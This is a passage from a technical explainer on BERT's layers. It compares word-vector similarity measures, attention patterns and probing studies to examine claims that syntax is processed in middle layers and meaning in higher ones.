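# Checking findings about BERT's word vectors against its attention patterns, layer by layer

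## BERT's layers, word vectors and attention weights

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. For each word in a sentence, it computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. "Bush" has one vector in "Don't beat around the bush" and another in "There's a small bush in the garden", two sentences from *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (2023). BERT also computes attention weights, which set how much each word's vector draws on the other words. If a researcher finds that the two vectors for "bush" differ, an obvious next step is to check whether the attention weights around "bush" differ too, and at what depth in the network. How useful that comparison is depends on how the weights and the vectors are related.

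### Training and input

BERT is a transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. The original design had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation one word at a time. BERT uses only the encoder, so each word can draw on the words both before and after it, rather than only those before it as in a decoder.

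In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on two tasks that need only raw text. For the first, they picked 15% of the words or word pieces at random, and the model had to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked items with a mask symbol, which is why BERT is called a masked language model, replaced 10% with a random item, and left 10% unchanged. This mixture was meant to reduce the mismatch with ordinary use, where the mask symbol never appears. For the second task, the model received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second actually followed the first, which it did half the time. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. It had no grammatical labels, so whatever BERT encodes about grammar is a by-product of these two tasks.

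BERT processes text as tokens. Its vocabulary of 30,000 tokens includes common words whole, while rarer words are split into pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) analysed newspaper text in which about 8% of words were split. The input also contains two special tokens. [CLS] stands at the start of every input, and its final vector was used for the next-sentence task. [SEP] marks the end of each stretch of text. Many later studies treat the [CLS] vector as a summary of the sentence, though Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful summary without further training on a specific task.

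Before the first layer, each token's vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position, and the stretch of text it belongs to. Neighbouring words have had no influence yet, so the vectors for "bush" in the idiom and "bush" in the garden differ only because of the word's position in each sentence.

Devlin and colleagues released the model in two main sizes:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
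|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Numbers in each vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Attention heads in all | 144 | 384 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 340 million |

Most studies of BERT's internals use the base version, which has 12 layers. The large version has 24, so comparisons between the two match layers by relative depth. For example, layer 8 in the base version corresponds to layer 16 in the large version.

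### One layer, step by step

A layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a vector of the same length for each. It first applies attention, then a feed-forward step.

Attention runs in several heads side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In both versions of BERT these have 64 numbers. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token in the input, i included. That gives one score per token. The head divides the scores by the square root of 64, which is 8, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of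 all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key.

In a simplified example, the input is three tokens, "dry bush burned", without [CLS] and [SEP], and in one head the query of "bush" has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of "dry", "bush" and "burned". Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score (7.39, 2.72 and 1.00) and divides by the total, 11.11, giving weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division by 8, "dry" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that the gradients used in training become extremely small when the weights are this uneven.

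Now let the value vectors have two numbers instead of 64: (1, 0) for "dry", (0, 1) for "bush" and (1, 1) for "burned". The head's output for "bush" is

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33).

In each layer of BERT-base, twelve heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to having each head work independently and adding the results.

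The layer adds the attention output to the token's old vector, and this addition is called the residual connection. If the vector of "bush" was (3, 1) on entering the layer, and the head above is the only one, the sum is (3.76, 1.33). A normalisation step then rescales the numbers.

Attention weights alone can overstate how much other tokens change a word's vector, because the residual connection adds the old vector back in. In the example, "bush" gives 76% of its attention to the other two tokens, yet most of its new vector comes from its old one. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each token's vector, as it leaves the attention step, into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then compared their lengths. On Wikipedia text, the part from other tokens averaged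 18.8% in BERT-base, whereas the attention weights alone would have suggested 97.1%. By the same measure, the toy example comes to 19% before normalisation. Individual tokens in the Wikipedia text ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, and the calculation doesn't include the feed-forward step. The low average makes sense given BERT's training, because when a word is unmasked and fits its surroundings, the right prediction is the word itself.

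The last step, the feed-forward step, handles each token separately but uses the same weights for all of them. It expands each token's vector to four times its length (3,072 numbers in BERT-base), sets some of the numbers to zero or close to it, and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers. A second residual connection and another normalisation follow.

### Reading an attention matrix

For each sentence, every head produces a square table of weights with one row and one column per token. Here is the full table for the three-token example, with made-up numbers in the first and third rows.

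| Token being updated | "dry" | "bush" | "burned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dry" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| "bush" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| "burned" | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Row i holds the weights that token i's update gives to each token's value vector. Each row sums to 1, including the row for "bush", which holds the three weights calculated above. Column j holds the weights given to token j's value vector in the updates of all the tokens. Column totals vary, with the column for "bush" adding up to 1.58 and the one for "burned" to 0.57.

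The terms "outgoing" and "incoming" attention can mislead, because content travels in the opposite direction to attention. A token's outgoing attention is its row, the attention it gives to other tokens, and this governs what flows into its own vector. Its incoming attention is its column, and this governs what flows from it into the vectors of others. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) measured incoming attention as the sum of the weights that a word receives from all other tokens, which for "bush" would be 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34. That sum does not directly measure how "bush" itself changes in this layer. To explain a shift in the vector of "bush", a researcher needs its row, because the column shows where the word's content went.

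BERT splits some words into several pieces, so filling in such a table by word requires a rule for handling them. Clark and colleagues summed the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so each row still adds up to 1. Liu and Wu used the first piece's vector for the whole word.

### Why attention serves as a check

Attention is the only operation in a layer that involves more than one token. The feed-forward step, the residual connections and the normalisation each work on one token at a time, and *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the design the same way. Without attention, BERT would give "bush" the same vector in every sentence where it stood in the same position. Any effect the surrounding words have on that vector therefore comes through attention.

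Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved a more exact version for decoder-only models. When one token's vector changes slightly, the effect on a head's output for another token always includes the attention weight between them as a factor, so if that weight is zero, the small change has no effect on that output. The algebra for a single head does not depend on the decoder design, so it also holds for BERT.

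Attention can serve as a check on findings about word vectors. Clark and colleagues presented their analysis of attention as a complement to work on vectors, and they thought an attention weight was easy to interpret because it measures how much one word counts in computing another word's next vector. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of some 150 studies, noted that this reading is disputed, partly because the steps after attention transform its output further.

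The architecture only partly supports the check. Context has to arrive through attention, but a word's vectors can differ between two contexts even when the weights are the same, because the weights may apply to different content. If "thorny" replaces "dry" in the example, with a value vector of (0, 1) and all the weights unchanged, the output for "bush" goes from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.09, 1.00). In a real model, the new word would usually have a new key as well, so the weights would change somewhat. Conversely, Xu and colleagues proved that a head can give a token a large weight and still make no use of it.

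Because of the residual connection, what attention adds to the vector for "bush" in layer 3 can still be there in layer 9. The vector at layer 9 accumulates everything up to that point, while the attention weights at layer 9 belong to that layer only. A gap between two vectors that shows up late in the network may have entered much earlier, so there is no strong reason to expect the curves for vector gaps and attention weights to peak at the same layer.

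### The claim about depth

Researchers nonetheless interpret both curves using the same well-known account of what BERT's layers do. That account relies on the distinction between syntax, which is how words combine into phrases and sentences (for example, which noun is the subject of "burned" or which noun "dry" describes), and semantics, which is what the words and sentences mean.

*What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) reported that, roughly, information about surface features is strongest in BERT's lower layers, information about syntax in its middle layers, and information about meaning in its higher layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported a similar order on average, though not for every sentence.

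BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but people still argue about its layers, partly because so much of the evidence comes from it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025, and found that BERT supplied 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. They attribute this to BERT's early release, strong performance and suitability for many kinds of question, and they consider it a weakness of the field, since findings about one model may not hold for others. The number of such studies peaked in 2022, but new ones are still appearing. Liu and Wu extracted both the vectors and the attention weights from all 12 layers of BERT-base for 800 sentences from fiction. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses only the geometry of the vectors. It also relates its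 results to the order from syntax to semantics, but places syntax in the early layers rather than the middle ones.

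## Measuring how vectors change from layer to layer

Most researchers compare two of BERT's vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the result.

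The standard design takes one word in two sentences and computes the cosine between its two vectors at every layer. For "bush" in BERT-base this gives 13 values, counting the input vectors as layer 0. The cosine usually falls from layer 1 on, as attention mixes in the neighbouring words. A fall alone is weak evidence for an effect of the idiom, since the cosine would also fall for "bush" in two sentences about gardens. The design therefore needs a baseline pair, such as "bush" in two literal sentences of similar length. Any effect of the idiom would appear as a gap between the two curves.

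Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, extended the design from one pair of sentences to many. A word's "self-similarity" at a given layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors over all pairs of its contexts, and the study used words with at least five contexts. In BERT, as in ELMo and GPT-2, self-similarity fell with depth. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have separate senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation depends more on the variety of a word's contexts than on the number of its meanings.

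### Why raw cosines mislead

If a model's vectors were spread evenly across all directions, the average cosine between random words would be near 0. Ethayarajh found a clearly higher average in almost every layer of the three models. This unevenness is called anisotropy. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in layer 12. BERT's average was lower and peaked in the next-to-last layer. How to interpret a raw self-similarity score therefore depends on this average. A score of 0.95 suggests that context hardly matters if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the word's own vectors differ more than those of unrelated words.

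A single large coordinate that two vectors share can make their cosine high even if they differ in every other coordinate. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100, and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that BERT comes close to this case. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They then removed the largest contributor, recomputed the cosines and measured how well the new values accounted for the old ones (r², where 1 is perfectly and 0 is not at all). The table below shows some of their figures for BERT-base, with the fourth column calculated from the second and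 third.

| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one coordinate | Contribution of the other 767 | r² after removing that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 16% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 79% | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 82% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
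| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.12 | 0.21 |

A single coordinate accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.07 to 0.51. Between layers 11 and 12, the raw average drops, which would suggest that unrelated words are moving apart, but the contribution of the other 767 coordinates doubles.

The last column is more worrying for comparing pairs within a layer. At layer 11, r² is 0.05, so which pairs count as similar depends almost entirely on one of the 768 coordinates. If that coordinate were large but roughly constant, it would raise every cosine by a similar amount and r² would stay near 1. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates in the models they tested often took unusual values for full stops or the first token of the input. Setting these coordinates to zero also changed the models' predictions less than the coordinates' share of the cosine would suggest, although the mismatch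 was smaller in BERT's last layer than in GPT-2's.

### Correcting the curve

Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine of random pairs at the same layer. This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't fully undo the distortion. Suppose all vectors have length 1, two uses of "bush" have a cosine of 0.6, and random pairs average 0. If every vector gains one extra coordinate with the value 1, the cosine for "bush" rises to (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and the random average rises to 0.5. The adjusted value drops from 0.6 to 0.3, although the difference between the two "bush" vectors is the same as before.

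At least part of the decline in self-similarity with depth, which has been taken to show that words become more context-specific, seems to come from the measure. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most, self-similarity stayed high in all layers of every model they tested.

Standardising is a more thorough correction. It shifts and rescales each coordinate so that, over a large sample of text, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The rescaling matters as well as the shift. For example, the vectors (14, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.98. Suppose that, across the corpus, the first coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the means gives (4, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, 1), with a cosine of −0.94, which the first coordinate still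 dominates. Dividing by the standard deviations then puts all three coordinates on the same scale, giving (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), with a cosine of −0.5.

Another option is to replace each number with its rank inside the vector and correlate the ranks. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) become (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), whose correlation is 0.5. Using ranks gives one extreme value little weight in a vector of 768 numbers.

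Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human similarity ratings for four sets of word pairs. Standardising worked best overall and improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Using ranks improved it in every layer, though often by less. After correction, the later layers matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle ones, whereas the raw cosines had made word meaning appear to fade towards the top of the network. A correction can therefore change the shape of the layer profile that a researcher wants to compare with the attention curve.

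One can also rank the pair of interest among control pairs at the same layer. For example, the idiom pair for "bush" might have a lower cosine than 95 of 100 literal pairs at layer 6, but than only 60 of 100 at layer 11. Unlike the cosines themselves, these ranks are comparable across layers. Any coordinate that dominates the cosines also affects the ranking, so ranking makes more sense on standardised vectors.

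A baseline of words from the same sentence would also give a different curve across layers from a baseline of random words. In BERT, words from the same sentence are more alike than random words at every layer, but Ethayarajh found that this difference generally shrinks with depth. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which compared BERT with several versions of the Llama language model, likewise found that words within a sentence were generally least alike in BERT's late layers.

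Not every model needs correcting. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using one vector per text. In nine of the models, including BERT, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance; an even share in BERT-base would be about 0.13%. For these nine, the best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with the datasets' labels by 0.055 on average. Removing the dominant directions restored most of what cosine had lost. For the other ten, no alternative gave a usable gain. Multilingual BERT, trained in much the same way as BERT but on many languages, was among these ten, so a model doesn't necessarily have the problem just because a closely related model does.

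The correction may also remove useful information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many modern language models use extreme coordinates in their last layer as a rule of thumb for predicting frequent words. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue that the structure of syntax may favour anisotropic vectors, and that what people see in the geometry may largely reflect syntax and word frequency rather than meaning. If they are right, a correction could delete some of the signal that a study of syntax needs. Reporting the curve with and without the correction would show whether the conclusion depends on it.

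### Literal and metaphorical uses of the same word

Mao, Lin and Guerin (2021), in *Combining Pre-trained Word Embeddings and Linguistic Features for Sequential Metaphor Identification*, applied the two-context design to metaphor. In a corpus where annotators had marked words as literal or metaphorical, they found 1,516 words with both labels and paired a literal use of each word with a metaphorical one. For "wash", the pair was washing up and washing down a meal with claret. At each layer of BERT-large, they computed the cosine between the two vectors in each pair and averaged the results. They also trained a metaphor detector on each layer's vectors.

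In layers 1 to 12, the detector did better when the average cosine was lower, with a correlation of −0.96. In layers 13 to 24, the correlation was only −0.51. The detector did best using layer 10, which corresponds to layer 5 of BERT-base. The average cosine was lowest at layer 24, but the detector did poorly using the top four layers. Mao and colleagues suggest that the top layers are too specialised for BERT's training task, and that the middle layers balance general and task-specific information.

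The correlation of −0.96 is weak evidence despite its size, because it rests on twelve points in order of depth, and any two quantities that change steadily over twelve layers will correlate strongly. The cosines were not adjusted for the similarity of random pairs or compared with those for pairs of literal uses, so the drop may be largely the one that Ethayarajh found for words in general. The upper half of the network is more informative because the two measures disagree there. Literal and metaphorical uses are furthest apart at layer 24, but a detector has more trouble telling them apart there than at layer 10, so evidently two vectors can be far apart because of differences other than the one the researcher is studying.

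### Separation between groups

Cosine compares vectors two at a time. For whole groups of sentences, such as examples of different constructions, some researchers use the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced to measure how well a network's layers separate categories. The calculation standardises each coordinate, halves the results and measures the straight-line distances between points. Then

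GDV = (mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups) / √D,

where D is the number of coordinates. Random labels give a value near 0, and perfect separation gives −1. With one coordinate and two equal groups, one entirely at 0 and the other entirely at 1, standardising and halving moves the groups to −0.5 and 0.5. The distance within each group is 0 and the distance between them is 1, so the GDV is −1. For more realistic data, Schilling and colleagues drew two clouds of points centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Narrow clouds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scored −0.72. Wide, overlapping ones, with a standard deviation of 1, scored −0.14.

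The GDV standardises each coordinate, so no single coordinate can dominate it as one can with raw cosine. Dividing by √D allows comparisons between layers of different widths, such as those of BERT-base and BERT-large. Schilling and colleagues saw the GDV fall over about 30 layers even in a network trained on images of handwritten digits without labels. This is relevant to BERT because its training text had no labels for grammar. Liu and Wu computed the GDV of BERT's [CLS] vector at each layer for four constructions.

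A good score shows only that the groups differ somehow. One of the four constructions always contains the word "way", as in "He fought his way to the top", and a shared word could separate a group even without an abstract pattern.

### Plots in two dimensions

Many studies also plot the vectors of each layer as dots on a page and look for clusters. Squeezing 768 dimensions into two always loses something. Four points can be equally far from one another in three dimensions, at the corners of a pyramid, but no four points on a page can. The common methods differ in what they try to keep:

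- Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the dots so that their distances match the original ones as closely as possible overall. Individual distances can still be well off.
- t-SNE tries to keep each point close to its original neighbours. Gaps between clusters are unreliable, and the picture can change with the settings. One of these is perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, which Liu and Wu set to 30.
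- UMAP also favours neighbourhoods and may misrepresent distances.

A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. Points that are far apart in the full space can end up close together in the projection. Schilling and colleagues proposed a numerical score partly because it is hard to tell which of two layers separates the groups better by comparing such plots.

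*LayerFlow*, a visual tool by Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), puts the plots for successive layers side by side, draws lines that follow each word from one layer to the next, and marks where a plot misrepresents the full space. A computational linguist used it to explore several ambiguous words in BERT. For "cell", PCA separated the mobile phone sense from the others, and in layers 2, 4 and 5 it also separated biological cells from prison cells. In layers 4 and 5, the prison uses in the phrase "cell block" also split off, so part of the grouping followed neighbouring words and not only the sense.

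A version of UMAP plotted the vectors for "post" as distinct clusters in the early layers, but in the full space nearly all the vectors were so similar that a clustering algorithm put them in one group. Many dots in the plots of the first nine layers had the wrong neighbours. For "active", the plotted clusters matched those in the full space, and the middle layers separated uses before a noun ("active volcano") from uses after a verb ("the volcano is active"). This fits the account that places syntax in the middle layers, but the evidence is from one word, which was chosen to check whether the tool could reproduce this known pattern.

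*TopoAlign*, by Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), replaces the scatterplot with a graph. It divides the range of vector lengths into overlapping intervals and clusters the vectors within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes that share vectors. The tool can then match regions of one layer's graph with regions of another's.

Yan and colleagues applied it to 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, labelled with roles such as time and location. They had first trained BERT-base further to predict these same labels. At layer 3, the words clustered mainly by the word itself. By layer 7 most clusters contained a single role, though many roles were spread over several clusters, and by layer 12 these had merged into more unified groups. The order from word form to meaning resembles the familiar one, but the extra training rewarded the grouping by role seen at layer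 12.

### What a similarity curve leaves open

A cosine measures how far a vector has turned, but not in which direction. Suppose a vector's second coordinate encoded a word's grammatical role and its third encoded whether the word was used literally. If the vector starts at (1, 0, 0), a grammatical change might take it to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a semantic change might take it to (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with the starting point. "Bush" in "Don't beat around the bush" is part of an idiom, but it also differs from "bush" in "There's a small bush in the garden" in its article, position and grammatical role. A better control, such as "Don't walk around the bush", removes several of these differences, but the curve still can't show what kind of difference remains.

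The curve also doesn't show how a difference arose, since a gap at one layer may have begun several layers earlier and grown in the feed-forward steps in between. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared whole layers within and across models. They found that neighbouring layers are the most alike, and that across models, layers at the same relative depth resemble each other more than layers at different depths, which supports matching the layers of BERT-base and BERT-large by relative depth. They also noted that such an analysis "does not tell us absolute facts about a model". To find out which property a layer's vectors encode, researchers usually train probes, small classifiers that predict a specific label, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors.

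## Where probes find syntax and meaning

To probe layer 6 of BERT for parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and saves each word's layer-6 vector. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those vectors alone. The simplest probe multiplies a vector's 768 numbers by a learned matrix to get one score per part of speech, then picks the highest. BERT's weights stay frozen, because training them could change the vectors to fit the labels. The researcher tests the probe on new sentences and repeats the procedure at every layer. The test scores, ordered by depth, form the layer profile.

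A high score means that a simple classifier can read the property from the vectors, but BERT may not use it. A low score doesn't rule out that the information is there in a form the classifier can't read. Probing is older than BERT. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, link its rise to multilayer recurrent networks, an earlier design for language modelling and translation.

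A probe can also work on a weighted mix of layers:

mixed vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L).

Here h₀ to h_L are one word's vectors at layers 0 to L, and γ is an overall scale. The weights s₀ to s_L come from a softmax, like attention weights. The probe learns γ and the weights together with the classifier. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task.

### The order of eight tasks

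Before networks like BERT, language software usually worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones dealt with names, roles and references. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They used eight labelling tasks:

- Part of speech: whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on.
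- Constituents: what type of phrase a stretch of text is, such as a noun phrase.
- Dependencies: the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject.
- Entities: whether a name belongs to a person, an organisation or a place.
- Semantic roles: who did what to whom.
- Proto-roles: finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose.
- Relations: how two nouns are connected in meaning, for example as cause and effect.
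- Coreference: whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

The probe received only the vectors inside the one or two stretches of text it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. The score was F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and drops for both missed and wrong labels.

Tenney and colleagues summarised depth in two ways. The first summary uses the mixing weights of a probe with access to all layers. Its "centre of gravity" is the average layer number, weighted by s:

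centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ.

In a toy network with layers 0 to 3 and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the centre of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0.

The other summary comes from a series of probes. One sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1,

and the "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

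expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to L.

Suppose the F1 scores in the toy network are 80, 88, 92 and 93. The gains are 8, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 13 = 19/13, or about 1.46. This calculation leaves out the 80 points available at layer 0 and the 7 points that the probe never reaches.

The toy network has a centre of gravity of 2.0 and an expected layer of 1.46. They differ because the expected layer reflects how early the probe can start giving right answers, while the centre of gravity is computed from the mixing weights, which reflect which layers help most when all of them are available.

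In BERT-large, both summaries gave the same order for five of the tasks: parts of speech, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base had much the same order at about the same relative depths. This ordering is the main evidence for the idea that BERT processes syntax before meaning.

The depths themselves are less clear. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many answers from shallow statistics and needs the later layers only for harder examples. In one of their datasets, the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before any attention. An expected layer therefore depends partly on how many easy examples a dataset contains. Entity labelling, for example, is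 a task about meaning, but it had a low expected layer because many names need little context.

Information for the semantic tasks was generally spread across the whole network rather than clustered at the top, while the syntactic tasks tended to have their weights on a few layers. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were close to equal, and predictions for the non-trivial examples became correct gradually over nearly all the layers. A centre of gravity does not show this spread, because exactly equal weights on layers 0 to 24 would give a value of 12, which looks like a preference for the middle layer. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise.

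Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base at first labelled "toronto" as a city. After they had identified its semantic role, as the thing being "smoked", they changed the entity label to organisation, meaning the sports team. The role came before the correct entity type, which reverses the average order.

### Ten questions about whole sentences

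Jawahar and colleagues probed each layer of BERT-base with ten sentence-level tasks. The tasks came from an existing test suite, which had already sorted them into surface, syntactic and semantic groups. The table gives the best layer for each task and how much of that layer's accuracy remained at the top layer.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
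| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
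| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced at random | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses have been swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

The surface tasks do peak early, but the rest of the table fits the well-known summary less well. Rogers and colleagues called the summary's conclusion surprising because only one semantic task peaked at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at the same layers, two of them at layer 9.

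Some of the peaks are also very slight. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so its peak at layer 9 means almost nothing. Tense and number are odd choices for semantic tasks anyway, since English often marks them with a word ending.

Only one task peaks at layer 12, and it involves detecting whether a noun or verb has been randomly replaced. This closely resembles BERT's training, in which some of the words to predict had been swapped for random ones. Rogers and colleagues describe the final layers as the most specialised for the training task, so the task's similarity to training, rather than its reliance on meaning, could explain the late peak.

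The layer at which a probe finds information also depends on which vector it reads. Jawahar and colleagues probed the vector of the [CLS] token, which starts with no information about the sentence and collects it through attention. In the word-content task, the input vectors of the words already identify them, yet the probe on [CLS] scores only 24.9% at layer 1 and does not reach 69.8% until layer 4. A profile taken from [CLS] therefore shows when information becomes readable there, which may be several layers after it became readable in the vectors of the words themselves.

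A test of subject-verb agreement avoided this problem by using the vector of the verb itself, which the researchers had masked. The probe had to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" stands between the plural subject and its verb, and linguists call such a noun an attractor. These are some of the accuracies (%) by number of attractors:

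| Layer | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

At layer 1, the probe does far worse than chance when there are attractors, as it would if it relied on the nearest noun. Accuracy with one or two attractors peaks at layer 8. This is better evidence for syntax in the middle layers than most of the ten sentence tasks provide, because relying on the nearest noun would give the wrong answer. With four attractors, though, even the best layer does no better than chance.

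Phrase type, by contrast, was clearest at layer 1. Jawahar and colleagues built a vector for each of 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other stretches of text, then used an algorithm to sort the vectors into ten clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the phrase types on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 8 and was 0.19 at layer 12.

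Rogers and colleagues cite another study in which probes found phrase boundaries and parts of speech best in the middle layers, and they point out that the studies used different tasks. The method probably matters too, because clustering depends on whatever dominates the distances between vectors, much as cosine similarity does, while a trained probe can rely on just the few directions that help. Phrase type could stop dominating the distances after layer 1 and still become easier for a probe to detect.

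### Syntax trees as distances

In the tasks so far, a probe predicts one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors encode whole syntax trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "dry bush burned", "dry" depends on "bush", which depends on "burned". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 for "dry" and "bush" and 2 for "dry" and "burned".

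Their structural probe multiplies every word's vector by a single learned matrix B. It then treats the squared straight-line distance between two words as an estimate of their tree distance:

d(i, j)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|².

Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between this number and the true tree distance, over all pairs of words within each sentence in a parsed set. The same B is used for every sentence.

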